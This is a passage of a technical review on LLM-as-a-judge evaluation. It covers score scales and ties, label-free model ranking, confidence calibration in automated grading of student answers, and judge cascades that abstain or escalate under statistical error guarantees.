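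The likely cause is that the judge writes only one of the arguments it could have made. Suppose 60% of its possible arguments would lead to a score of 8 and 40% to a 5. Before it writes anything, its probabilities should be 0.6 and 0.4, for a mean of 6.8. After it writes an argument for an 8, it might give that score a probability of 0.98, which raises the mean to 7.94. The remaining 0.02 covers only the uncertainty about which score that argument supports, and leaves out the uncertainty about which argument the judge would write. The feedback model in *Constitutional AI* became overconfident in the same way.

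Wang and colleagues did not test averaging over several arguments. Landesberg tried a similar method without written reasoning, averaging five scores per answer on 500 prompts. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which suggests that the extra scores added little information about which answer was best.

Reasoning can still help. On one benchmark, Prometheus compared pairs with 75.4% accuracy when it reasoned first and 33.4% when it did not. Wang and colleagues tested only short explanations from older models, so their results may not apply to current models trained to reason at length.

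### Adding more levels

Widening the scale often fails to reduce ties because judges tend to choose round numbers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 1–9 scale with 1–99, GPT-4o's modes tied on 20% of pairs instead of 17%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. In one test on the wider scale, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them. GPT-5's use of roughly 20 values in Landesberg's experiment would be consistent with the same habit, since there are 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. The wider scale did reduce ties, from 16% to 3%, when Wang and colleagues took the mean and rounded it to a whole number.

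Having a limited number of score levels matters less than how the judge uses them. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Going from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery by less than three percentage points. GPT-5 probably lost much more because it gave similar answers the same score.

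Girrbach and colleagues compared 5-point and 10-point scales by checking 12 judges against GPT-4's preferences. Their figures imply these results for two of the judges:

| Judge | Ties, 5-point | Ties, 10-point | Accuracy, 5-point | Accuracy, 10-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |

Accuracy here counts ties as half right. The wider scale helped Llama, but InternLM replaced half its ties with choices that were no better than guesses. The ratings were also unstable. Over ten runs on the same answer, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

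### Agreement with people on different scales

Some pipelines report an AI judge's scores directly, so those scores have to match the ones people would give. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared average scores from 12 people and six AI models on 150 items. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and is lower when a judge is consistently too generous, even if it ranks the items perfectly. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, and lowest on 0–10, at 0.805. On 0–100 it was 0.840.

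The experiment changed the range of numbers but let raters use fractions on every scale, so 3.7 out of 5 was as available as 74 out of 100. The result is therefore not evidence that coarse scores are better. If a wider range were harmful in itself, 0–100 should have done worst, and it did not.

The human raters may account for part of the dip at 0–10. On that scale, the AI models agreed with each other slightly more than on the others, while the human raters agreed slightly less. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–10 best for open-ended chatbot answers and 0–100 best for sentence similarity. These differences are weak evidence for a universal rule, because there were only 25 items per task and the raters were all graduate students. A developer who needs scores that match people's should test a few scales on the task.

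### Ranking models without labels

Developers also use judges to rank whole models by the average quality of their answers. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask when this is possible without trusted labels. They assume unlimited data, which rules out random variation. They prove that binary scores are enough to recover the true ranking under mild assumptions, but that with three or more score levels, some rankings cannot be recovered without prior knowledge about the judge.

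The first assumption, constancy, is that the judge makes the same errors at the same rates for every model it grades. The second, monotonicity, is that better answers are less likely to get the lowest score. Suppose a share π of a model's answers are correct, and the judge passes a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones. It then passes this share of the model's answers:

b + (a − b)π

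If a judge passes correct answers at rate a and incorrect answers at a lower rate b, a more accurate model has a higher pass rate. So if the judge passes 60% of one model's answers and 50% of another's, the first model is more accurate, but its true accuracy is unknown unless we know a and b. It would be 60% if a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, but 62.5% if a is 0.9 and b is 0.1.

With three levels, the same scores can support opposite rankings:

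| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge scores 1, 2 and 3 | 30%, 50%, 20% | 15%, 75%, 10% |
| True average if the judge is always right | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| True average if half of the answers that deserve a 3 get a 2 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

Y is better if the judge is always right, but X is better if the judge gives 3s less often than it should. Both kinds of judge satisfy the two assumptions, and the developer could not tell which kind it has by collecting more unlabelled data. The judge's errors shrink all the gaps between models by the same factor when scores are binary, but with three levels they can also change how much a 3 should count relative to a 1.

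Prior knowledge, such as evidence that the judge rarely fails to give a 3 when one is deserved, can settle how the models rank. Some models' scores are also so far apart that no plausible pattern of errors would reverse their order.

In practice, a judge's error rates can easily differ between models. Suppose X gets 40% of questions right and Y gets 50%, and the judge passes 90% of correct answers from both. If X writes more persuasively, the judge might pass 30% of its wrong answers but only 10% of Y's. The judge would then pass 54% of X's answers and 50% of Y's, so even binary scores would rank the worse model first. Vossler and colleagues allow for one such bias, a judge's preference for its own answers, by using at least two judges and four models and ignoring the scores each judge gives itself.

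They also built a ranking method that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's errors. On a set of summaries rated on a scale with several levels, one version of the method and a simple average of the scores both had a correlation of 0.885 with the human ranking. The main difference was in the uncertainty they reported. The new method's 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 92% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard resampling method. Scores with several levels can therefore still rank models well in practice, but a developer who ignores the judge's possible errors will be too confident in the result.

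### Why the results are compatible

Binary scores can be good for ranking models and bad for choosing an answer because ranking averages over many questions. Suppose a judge passes 80% of one model's answers and 77% of another's, independently on each question. On any one question, the two answers get the same verdict 66% of the time, so the judge often can't choose between them. Over 10,000 questions, the difference of three percentage points is about five times its standard error. The ties don't affect the ranking, which depends only on the pass rates.

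The theorem also assumes that the developer has no labels, whereas Landesberg and Wang and colleagues tested their methods against reference preferences. If the developer has enough labelled examples to estimate how often the judge confuses each pair of levels, and constancy holds, the developer can correct the three-level scores and recover the ranking.

A judge's agreement with people's scores is separate from its ability to select the best answer. A judge that adds one point to every score would agree less closely with people but select the same answers. Another judge could give four similar answers the same score of 4 out of 5 and match people's ratings closely, yet leave the choice between them to chance.

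## Confidence scores in the automated grading of student answers

A judge can rank models correctly over thousands of questions and still misgrade individual answers. To choose which answers to escalate, a pipeline needs a confidence score for each verdict, and the developer needs to know whether that score is reliable enough to act on. Exam grading is a useful test because experts have already marked large collections of student answers and a teacher is available to review doubtful grades.

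Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three kinds of confidence score in seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The study used 8,392 long answers to chemistry questions (RiceChem) and two sets of short answers, 10,804 on science (SciEntsBank) and 3,559 on electronics (Beetle). The model saw a question, a student's answer and one rubric item, and had to say whether the answer satisfied that item, "yes" or "no".

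### Three ways to get a confidence score

The simplest method is self-report. The judge rates its confidence from 1 to 10 along with its verdict, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1, so that a 9 becomes 0.89.

In repeated sampling, the judge grades the same answer five times with some randomness. The confidence is the share of runs that agree with the majority, so four "yes" verdicts and one "no" give 0.8. With five runs and two possible verdicts, the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

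The third method uses token probability, the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" as it wrote its verdict. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.93 and "Yes" 0.04, its confidence in that verdict is their sum, 0.97.

The table averages the results over the three datasets. "Small" models have up to 20 billion parameters and "large" ones at least 70 billion.

| Method | Model calls | Calibration error, all models | AUROC, small | AUROC, large |
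|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1 | 0.166 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Repeated sampling | 5 | 0.229 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.235 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Self-reported confidence had the lowest calibration error on every dataset, for both small and large models. In the large models, token probability was slightly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, despite having the worst calibration. No method separated them well. With self-report, the best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average calibration error of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.67, where chance would give 0.5.

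Longer reasoning made no consistent difference to calibration. GPT-OSS-120B's calibration error varied by at most 0.009 across reasoning levels. The reasoning version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was better calibrated than the ordinary version on the chemistry answers but worse calibrated on the other two datasets.

Repeated sampling did badly because the judges repeated their mistakes across runs. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers, so average confidence was about 0.97, but the judges were right only about 74% of the time. That gap of 0.23 accounts for essentially all of the method's calibration error.

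### The confidence floor

Scores from the other two methods, self-report and token probability, also bunched near the top. Across both, 86% of scores were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2, a pattern Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues call a confidence floor. A cutoff of 0.8 would send at most 14% of these grades to a teacher, though a developer might consider it cautious. If 25 of every 100 grades are wrong, then even if all 14 escalated grades are among them, 11 of the remaining 86 are also wrong, an error rate of 13%.

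The researchers recommend setting the cutoff relative to the scores a judge produces. For example, a developer could escalate the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence scores, but tied scores can make this impossible. With repeated sampling, the only choices are to escalate about 5% of the answers, about 11%, or all of them.

Under a strict accuracy target, teachers would still have to mark most answers themselves. With a limit of 5% errors among the accepted grades, GPT-OSS-120B could grade 11.5% of the SciEntsBank answers, and the best result for any model was 19.5%. When confidence was measured by repeated sampling, almost no grades could be accepted even with a 10% limit, because most answers received the highest confidence score, including many that were graded wrongly.

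In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) report much higher coverage, with 35% to 65% of short answers graded automatically. Their system recalibrates its confidence and keeps learning from teachers' corrections. They also used a different standard, requiring a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80, so the results do not contradict each other. Quadratic weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones.

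### Finer rubrics and consensus

A judge can make more kinds of error when a rubric has more labels. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade SciEntsBank answers as correct or incorrect, and then with five labels that also distinguish partially correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and Cohen's κ from 0.51 to 0.34.

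The judge most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", a label that describes the student's answer and not the judge's own doubt.

Deng and colleagues then ran the judge ten times per answer and accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. Raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% had these effects:

| | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.2% → 85.6% | 92.8% → 54% |
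| Accuracy on accepted answers | 77.4% → 81.1% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

These figures imply that, with two labels, the judge was right on about 52% of the answers that the stricter rule removed. That is close to chance, so they were good candidates for review. With five labels, the stricter rule sent another 39% of all answers to teachers, although the judge was right on about 53% of them, only 11 points below its 64% accuracy on the answers the rule kept.

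### Why the studies favor different methods

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) also compared self-report, repeated sampling and token probability on SciEntsBank, and repeated sampling performed best. Cong, Hahn and colleagues tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 4,562 answers. They used a tenth of the answers to recalibrate each method by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. On the remaining answers, the calibration error was 0.029 for repeated sampling, 0.051 for self-report and 0.096 for token probability.

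The recalibration probably explains much of the reversal. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured raw scores, and repeated sampling did poorly mainly because its scores were too high, which a fitted curve can correct. Cong and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0, while the earlier comparison kept it at about 0.6 or 0.7. Higher temperatures may have revealed uncertainty that did not show up in five similar runs. Although the average error was low, repeated sampling was off by 0.279 in its worst confidence bin.

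A broader benchmark does not settle the dispute because it tested only repeated sampling. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade answers to 14 questions, five times each, and compared 14 ways of measuring the variation. Entropy, which is higher when the grades are spread more evenly over more values, had the best average rank. When the measures were ranked by AUROC, it averaged 4.71, only slightly ahead of the share of grades that matched the most common one, at 4.82.

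With only two possible grades, entropy and the majority's share rank answers in the same order. With more grades, the rankings can differ. The grades 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and the grades 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 both have a majority share of 0.6, but the second set has higher entropy (0.95 against 0.67). But entropy ignores the distance between grades, so 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 has the same entropy as 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, though a teacher would worry more about the first set.

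The ranking of the measures varied more between questions than between models or prompts. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader, comparing the written explanations worked better than comparing the grades. Developers should therefore test the measures on the exam and grader they plan to use.

Developers can also combine the scores. Cong and colleagues trained a small model on all three, plus the length of the student's answer and a measure of how mixed the human marks were for similar answers. Rejecting the least confident 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest from 70.4% to about 90%. They treat mixed marks as a sign of irreducible uncertainty, but they grouped similar answers without considering the questions. "It gets warmer" could be right for one question and wrong for another, and a teacher who read the question would have no doubt which. Some of this uncertainty is therefore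 reducible, so those answers are better candidates for human review than the term "irreducible" suggests.

### Overconfidence in judges of AI outputs

The best method also varies among judges that compare chatbot answers. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs in which one answer is right and the other subtly wrong. These are the calibration errors for four of them, with ten runs for repeated sampling:

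| Judge | Self-report | Repeated sampling | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Repeated sampling had a lower error than self-report for only five of the 14 judges. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, so its high confidence was almost no guide to whether it was right. Some judges did far worse than chance, with Mistral-Nemo at 20%. Such low accuracy on a two-way choice suggests that the scoring also counted other outcomes as errors, perhaps including verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. If so, the figures overstate how overconfident the judges were in their choices.

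Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by giving one model the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several judges. A large Qwen model in this role reached 86.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.064, compared with 80.0% and 0.108 for majority voting. The choice of model mattered, because GPT-4o was right only 49.7% of the time even with the other judges' explanations.

Part of the cause may be how models produce confidence scores. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two models answering factual questions and found a compact set of internal components that inflated their stated confidence. Intervening on those components improved calibration. The experiment did not involve grading, but a judge that inflates its confidence scores in the same way would produce a confidence floor.

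A warning in the prompt is easier to add. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told LLM judges that they had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations. On 2,700 checks of whether a text was faithful to its source, this lowered the average calibration error by 3.6 percentage points for newer models and 4.5 for older ones. Asking a judge to argue both sides before deciding barely improved calibration. With both the warning and the request to argue both sides, the error fell from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

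Together, the two additions lowered the accuracy of older models by 1.8 points and raised that of newer ones by 0.7. They require no labelled data, but without it the developer can't tell when the warning has made a judge underconfident.

Self-reported confidence can also be used when a model doesn't provide token probabilities. Hsiao notes that Claude models have never given developers these probabilities and that Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Among the GPT models that still provided them, token probabilities held up better on subjective criteria for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but self-reported scores did for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Advice based on older judges, including the case for averaging over token probabilities, may therefore not apply to newer ones.

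### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

A developer with access to a judge's internals can use them to estimate its confidence instead of asking it for a number. Radharapu and colleagues did this with linear probes, which take the activations from a middle layer at the last token, multiply each by a learned weight and add up the results. They trained the probes on 4,000 verdicts already known to be right or wrong, minimising the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probe's output and the outcome (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong). An output of 0.7 gives a score of 0.09 if the verdict is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

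For a judge built on Llama 70B, the calibration errors were:

| Test | Self-report | Repeated sampling | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with checkable answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The training data came from the same collections as the first two tests, so the last two show how well the probe works on new material. It still did best on JudgeBench, but was too cautious on the easier RewardBench. The probe needs about a tenth as much computation as repeated sampling with ten runs. Developers may have to retrain it whenever they change the judge.

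On JudgeBench, the probe roughly halved the calibration error of self-report but was not much better at finding errors, with AUROC rising only from 0.580 to 0.581. A developer who wants to choose answers for review should compare AUROC before adopting a probe.

### Recalibrating 200 grades

Suppose a teacher marks 200 answers that a judge has already graded. Sorting the judge's verdicts by stated confidence gives four bins:

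| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 9 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

The judge's average confidence is 0.913, but its accuracy is 0.765. It is overconfident in every bin, so its calibration error equals the difference, 0.148. Accuracy still rises steadily with confidence, and the AUROC is 0.72, close to the best that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found for any model and method.

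The developer recalibrates the score by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy in its bin, so that 0.90 becomes 0.70. This does not change the order of the answers or the AUROC.

If an error counts as 1, a review counts as 0.2, and the teacher is always right, Chow's rule is to accept a grade when its probability of being correct is at least 0.8. Using the stated confidence, the pipeline accepts all 200 grades, including 47 errors. Using the recalibrated figures, it sends the 100 answers in the two lower bins to the teacher, and 11 errors remain among the other 100. The total loss falls from 47 to 31.

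The developer could have escalated the same 100 answers by setting a cutoff of 0.95 on the original scores. Recalibration helped find that cutoff, but the badly calibrated scores already ranked the answers well enough.

Calculations that treat the scores as probabilities need the recalibrated figures. For another 1,000 answers with the same mix, the stated scores imply 87 errors, while the measured accuracy implies 235. Combining judges makes the problem worse. If two judges with this record each pass an answer at 0.90, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.99, assuming independent evidence and an even prior. With the recalibrated figure of 0.70 for each, the result is 0.84.

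Two hundred answers are enough to find large gaps between confidence and accuracy, but too few to support a strict error-rate target. The highest-confidence bin has 2 errors in 40 answers, or 5%, but a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from under 1% to 17%. Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee requires more labels or a more cautious cutoff.

Recalibrated confidence scores can also be wrong on different material. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that features of the questions and answers changed the relationship between confidence and accuracy two to five times as much for self-reported confidence as for the other methods. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines the effect of fitting a correction on one task and using it on another, which it says earlier studies of AI judges had not tested. If the next exam is harder and only 70% of the verdicts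 with a confidence score of 0.95 are right, the pipeline will keep accepting them until someone marks a new sample.

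## Cascades of AI judges that abstain or escalate

A confidence cutoff that worked on 200 marked answers may have worked by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a procedure for choosing a cutoff that keeps an AI judge's disagreements with people under a stated limit, with a known risk of failure. The judge compares two answers and picks one only if its confidence reaches the cutoff. Otherwise it escalates the pair to a stronger judge with its own cutoff. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the cascade abstains.

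### Simulated annotators

The procedure works with any confidence score, but the judge abstains often if the score is poor at separating correct judgments from incorrect ones. Jung and colleagues found that the usual scores were far too high. On pairs of summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority of human annotators 76% of the time, and its calibration error was about 0.195 for both token probability and self-reported confidence.

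Their alternative imitates a panel of people. The researchers show the judge five comparisons with one human annotator's choices and have it predict that person's choice on a new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the five probabilities. If the judge's probabilities that summary A is preferred are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7.

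With simulated annotators, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on the summaries fell to 0.039, and its AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.755. When the researchers labeled the example comparisons at random, the calibration error still fell to 0.079, about three quarters of the full improvement. Imitating real people therefore explains only part of the benefit, and much of it seems to come from averaging over different prompts.

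### Testing a cutoff on labelled items

The developer first sets the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails, δ, both 10% here. People then label a calibration set. For each cutoff, the developer counts the items on which the judge's confidence reaches the cutoff, n, and how many of those the judge and people disagree on, k.

The observed rate, k/n, may be low by chance, so the test uses an upper bound on the true rate:

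upper bound = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n independent items when each has probability R. The bound is therefore the highest true rate that would still produce k or fewer disagreements at least 10% of the time. The search starts at a high cutoff and moves down until the bound exceeds α. With 100 calibration items, it might go like this:

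| Cutoff | Items at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 7.4% |
| 0.90 | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| 0.85 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.80 | 75 | 5 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| 0.75 | 88 | 8 | 9.1% | 14.3% |

The bound first exceeds 10% at 0.80, so the developer uses 0.85, which gives 60% coverage. Someone who looked only at the observed rate would have lowered the cutoff to 0.75.

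Trying many cutoffs normally makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the search can end on a cutoff whose true rate is too high only if the highest such cutoff passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The starting cutoff must have at least 22 items above it for the bound to fall below 10% if there are no disagreements, and at least 38 if there is one.

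In a cascade, the developer tests each judge on the items that all the earlier judges left undecided, and divides δ among the judges. With three judges, each test allows a 3.3% risk, so a judge with no disagreements needs 33 items to pass instead of 22. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it is under the limit if every judge's rate is.

### What the guarantee covers

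With these settings, at least nine in ten calibration sets will produce cutoffs at which people agree with at least 90% of the accepted verdicts. The 90% is an average over everything the cascade accepts. If it accepts 900 pairs of essays with a 5% disagreement rate and 100 pairs of code samples with a 50% rate, the overall rate is 9.5%, which is within the 10% limit even though its verdicts on code are no better than chance.

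The guarantee concerns agreement with the human majority, which can be wrong, and it does not cover items on which the cascade abstains. Suppose the cascade accepts 60% of items with a 10% error rate, and whoever reviews the rest gets 25% of them wrong. The whole pipeline's error rate is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 16%.

Finally, the calculation assumes that new items come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

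### The summarisation experiment

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all from 2024 or earlier, on pairs of summaries. They set a target of 90% agreement with people and a δ of 10%, and ran the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 items for calibration.

| Policy | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every pair | 100% | 0% |
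| GPT-4-turbo, cutoff of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cutoff based on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A cutoff based on the observed rate should fail about half the time, because the search lowers the cutoff until the observed rate is just under the limit, where the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. The cascade succeeded about as often as the theory guarantees, and its coverage was only two points lower. The two cheaper models supplied 56.5% of its verdicts.

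The cascade still left 44.3% of pairs without a verdict. To see which kinds of pairs it abstains on, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. The majority's share of the votes averaged 90.2% on pairs that received a verdict and 81.5% on pairs that didn't. The 81.5% reflects less agreement than it appears to, because random votes would give an average majority of 75% with three annotators and 69% with five. People seem to share much of the AI judges' uncertainty about the pairs without a verdict, so a single human reviewer's verdict would often be arguable too.

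Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many annotators it simulates. On chatbot answers with a target of 85% agreement, simulating five annotators cost 2.8 times as much in API fees as asking GPT-4-turbo once per pair, while simulating one cost 0.66 times as much. Going from one annotator to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost.

### Averaging over answer order

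In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a confidence score that takes less compute and corrects for a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position. They average the judge's probabilities over both answer orders, as Wang and colleagues did. For Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, this score's AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.704 for the probability from one order and 0.600 for simulated annotators.

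SCOPE also has a more lenient test. A cutoff passes if

disagreements ≤ α × accepted items − 1

In the calibration example, 0.80 passes because 5 is less than 6.5, but 0.75 fails because 8 is more than 7.8. SCOPE would therefore accept 75 items, while the binomial test would accept 60.

The higher coverage comes with a weaker guarantee. SCOPE keeps the error rate under the limit on average over all possible calibration sets, while Jung and colleagues' test limits the chance that the developer's own calibration set produces a cutoff with an error rate above the limit. In SCOPE's experiments with a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. With averages so close to the limit, many individual runs probably exceeded it.

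Coverage depended heavily on the judge and the material. At the 10% limit, Qwen2.5 7B gave verdicts on 25% of the MT-Bench pairs, while Qwen2.5 32B gave verdicts on 98% of the RewardBench pairs, where it was already 89% accurate without abstaining. Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many pairs as a cutoff based on the observed error rate. The gain presumably comes from averaging the probability over both orders of each pair, because the baseline used only one order and SCOPE's rule is stricter when the scores are the same.

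SCOPE needs token probabilities, which some providers no longer supply. The experiments excluded pairs that people had marked as ties, so they do not show how SCOPE handles two equally good answers.

### Retrieving evidence before abstaining

A judge that lacks a fact can look it up before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, an AI judge decides whether answers to factual questions are correct. If its uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, it reads the top three results of a web search and grades the answer again. It abstains only if its uncertainty about the new verdict exceeds a second cutoff.

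With an error limit of 20%, retrieval raised the coverage of a Qwen3 8B judge from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Much of the judge's uncertainty was therefore reducible. But with a limit of 5%, coverage was zero even with retrieval. Retrieval also made judges less certain on 14% to 29% of items, so the verdict after retrieval needs its own cutoff.

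The web changes after calibration, so the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later. Many of the pages returned were different, but the old cutoffs still kept the average error rate under the limit.

The guarantee has a gap because the proof covers a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, while the method searches every combination and picks the one with the highest coverage. With 1,000 calibration items there can be up to a million combinations, and some may pass by luck. The researchers describe a conservative version that divides δ by the number of combinations. With a 20% error limit and a δ of 5%, a judge that makes no errors needs 14 accepted items to pass the ordinary test, but 76 to pass the conservative one with a million combinations.

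In the main experiments, another AI model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The guarantee therefore applies to agreement with that model, and mistakes it shares with the judge do not count as errors.

### Shortlisting before deciding

When a judge chooses the best of many answers, higher confidence may no longer mean a higher chance of being right. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* measures how often, across pairs of confidence cutoffs, the stricter cutoff has lower agreement with people. The share would be 0 for an ideal confidence score and about 0.5 for a random one. When Qwen2.5 72B chose among summaries, the share was 0.14 with five candidates and 0.34 with 20. A search that starts at the strictest cutoff and stops at the first failure may then end almost immediately, so the judge abstains on nearly everything.

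The proposed solution starts with a shortlist. Suppose the developer has 100 labelled examples and wants the shortlist to include people's preferred answer 90% of the time. For each example, they record the judge's rank for that answer. If it was in the top three in at least 91 cases, new shortlists need three answers. The judge then picks the top answer only if its lead over the next one is large enough to pass a binomial test. With 20 summaries, the share of misordered cutoffs fell from 0.34 to 0.02 for the choice within the shortlist.

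If the shortlist contains the preferred answer 95% of the time and the final choice is right in 95% of those cases, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This also assumes that shortlists don't miss the preferred answer more often when the judge has a clear favorite. The researchers found support for this assumption in their data, but it could fail if a judge is most confident when it has overlooked the preferred answer.

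### The JEV cascade

JEV is a hosted model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no explanation. The company released it in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a first judge that escalates to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All four researchers are at Carnegie Mellon University and list no affiliation with TypeSafe. They acknowledge support from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a center at their university, and API credits from OpenAI.

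The main reason to use a cascade is to save money. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6. JEV was about as accurate as GPT-6 on tasks where the text itself shows the right verdict, such as rating the quality of a chat reply or checking whether an answer matches supplied evidence. It was less accurate on tasks where a judge has to work out the answer, by 14 percentage points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

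Li and colleagues do not set a limit on the error rate. They choose the lowest cutoff at which the cascade's accuracy stays within two points of GPT-6's on labelled items. One version of the rule uses the observed loss of accuracy, and a more cautious version uses a 95% confidence bound on it. The table shows results on items that played no part in choosing the cutoff:

| Material | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee, relative to GPT-6 |
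|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, 400 pairs | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench with answers from Claude, 170 pairs | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The first two rows use a single cutoff of 0.9, which the researchers chose based on the observed loss on 96 pairs. The last two rows come from a live test that used the cautious rule and 100 labelled pairs for each kind of material, under a protocol the researchers fixed in advance. PPE contains right and wrong answers on subjects such as mathematics, science and coding.

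The cascade kept nearly all of GPT-6's accuracy in every case, but the savings shrank as JEV got weaker. On the last set, JEV's confidence was low so often that the developer would save only 9%. The cascade could beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges made different errors, and the cascade used JEV's verdict only when JEV's confidence was high.

The cautious rule also did better across repeated random draws of labelled pairs. When Li and colleagues chose the cutoff by the observed loss, the cascade was more than two points worse than GPT-6 in 40% to 50% of draws. When they used the confidence bound with about 100 labels, this happened in about 5% of draws. Jung and colleagues had found a similar difference with older models and a different test.

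### Items unlike the calibration set

A cascade's guarantee can fail on material that differs from its calibration data. Jung and colleagues ran a mild test of this by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and grading answers from another. The cascade still met its 85% target in 91% of runs, although coverage fell to 55%. The test was mild because all the prompts came from the same website, so the kind of question stayed the same.

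A change in the mix of tasks reduced accuracy more in Li and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge, the rule based on observed loss set a cutoff of 0.7. The cascade was then 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the cutoff came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

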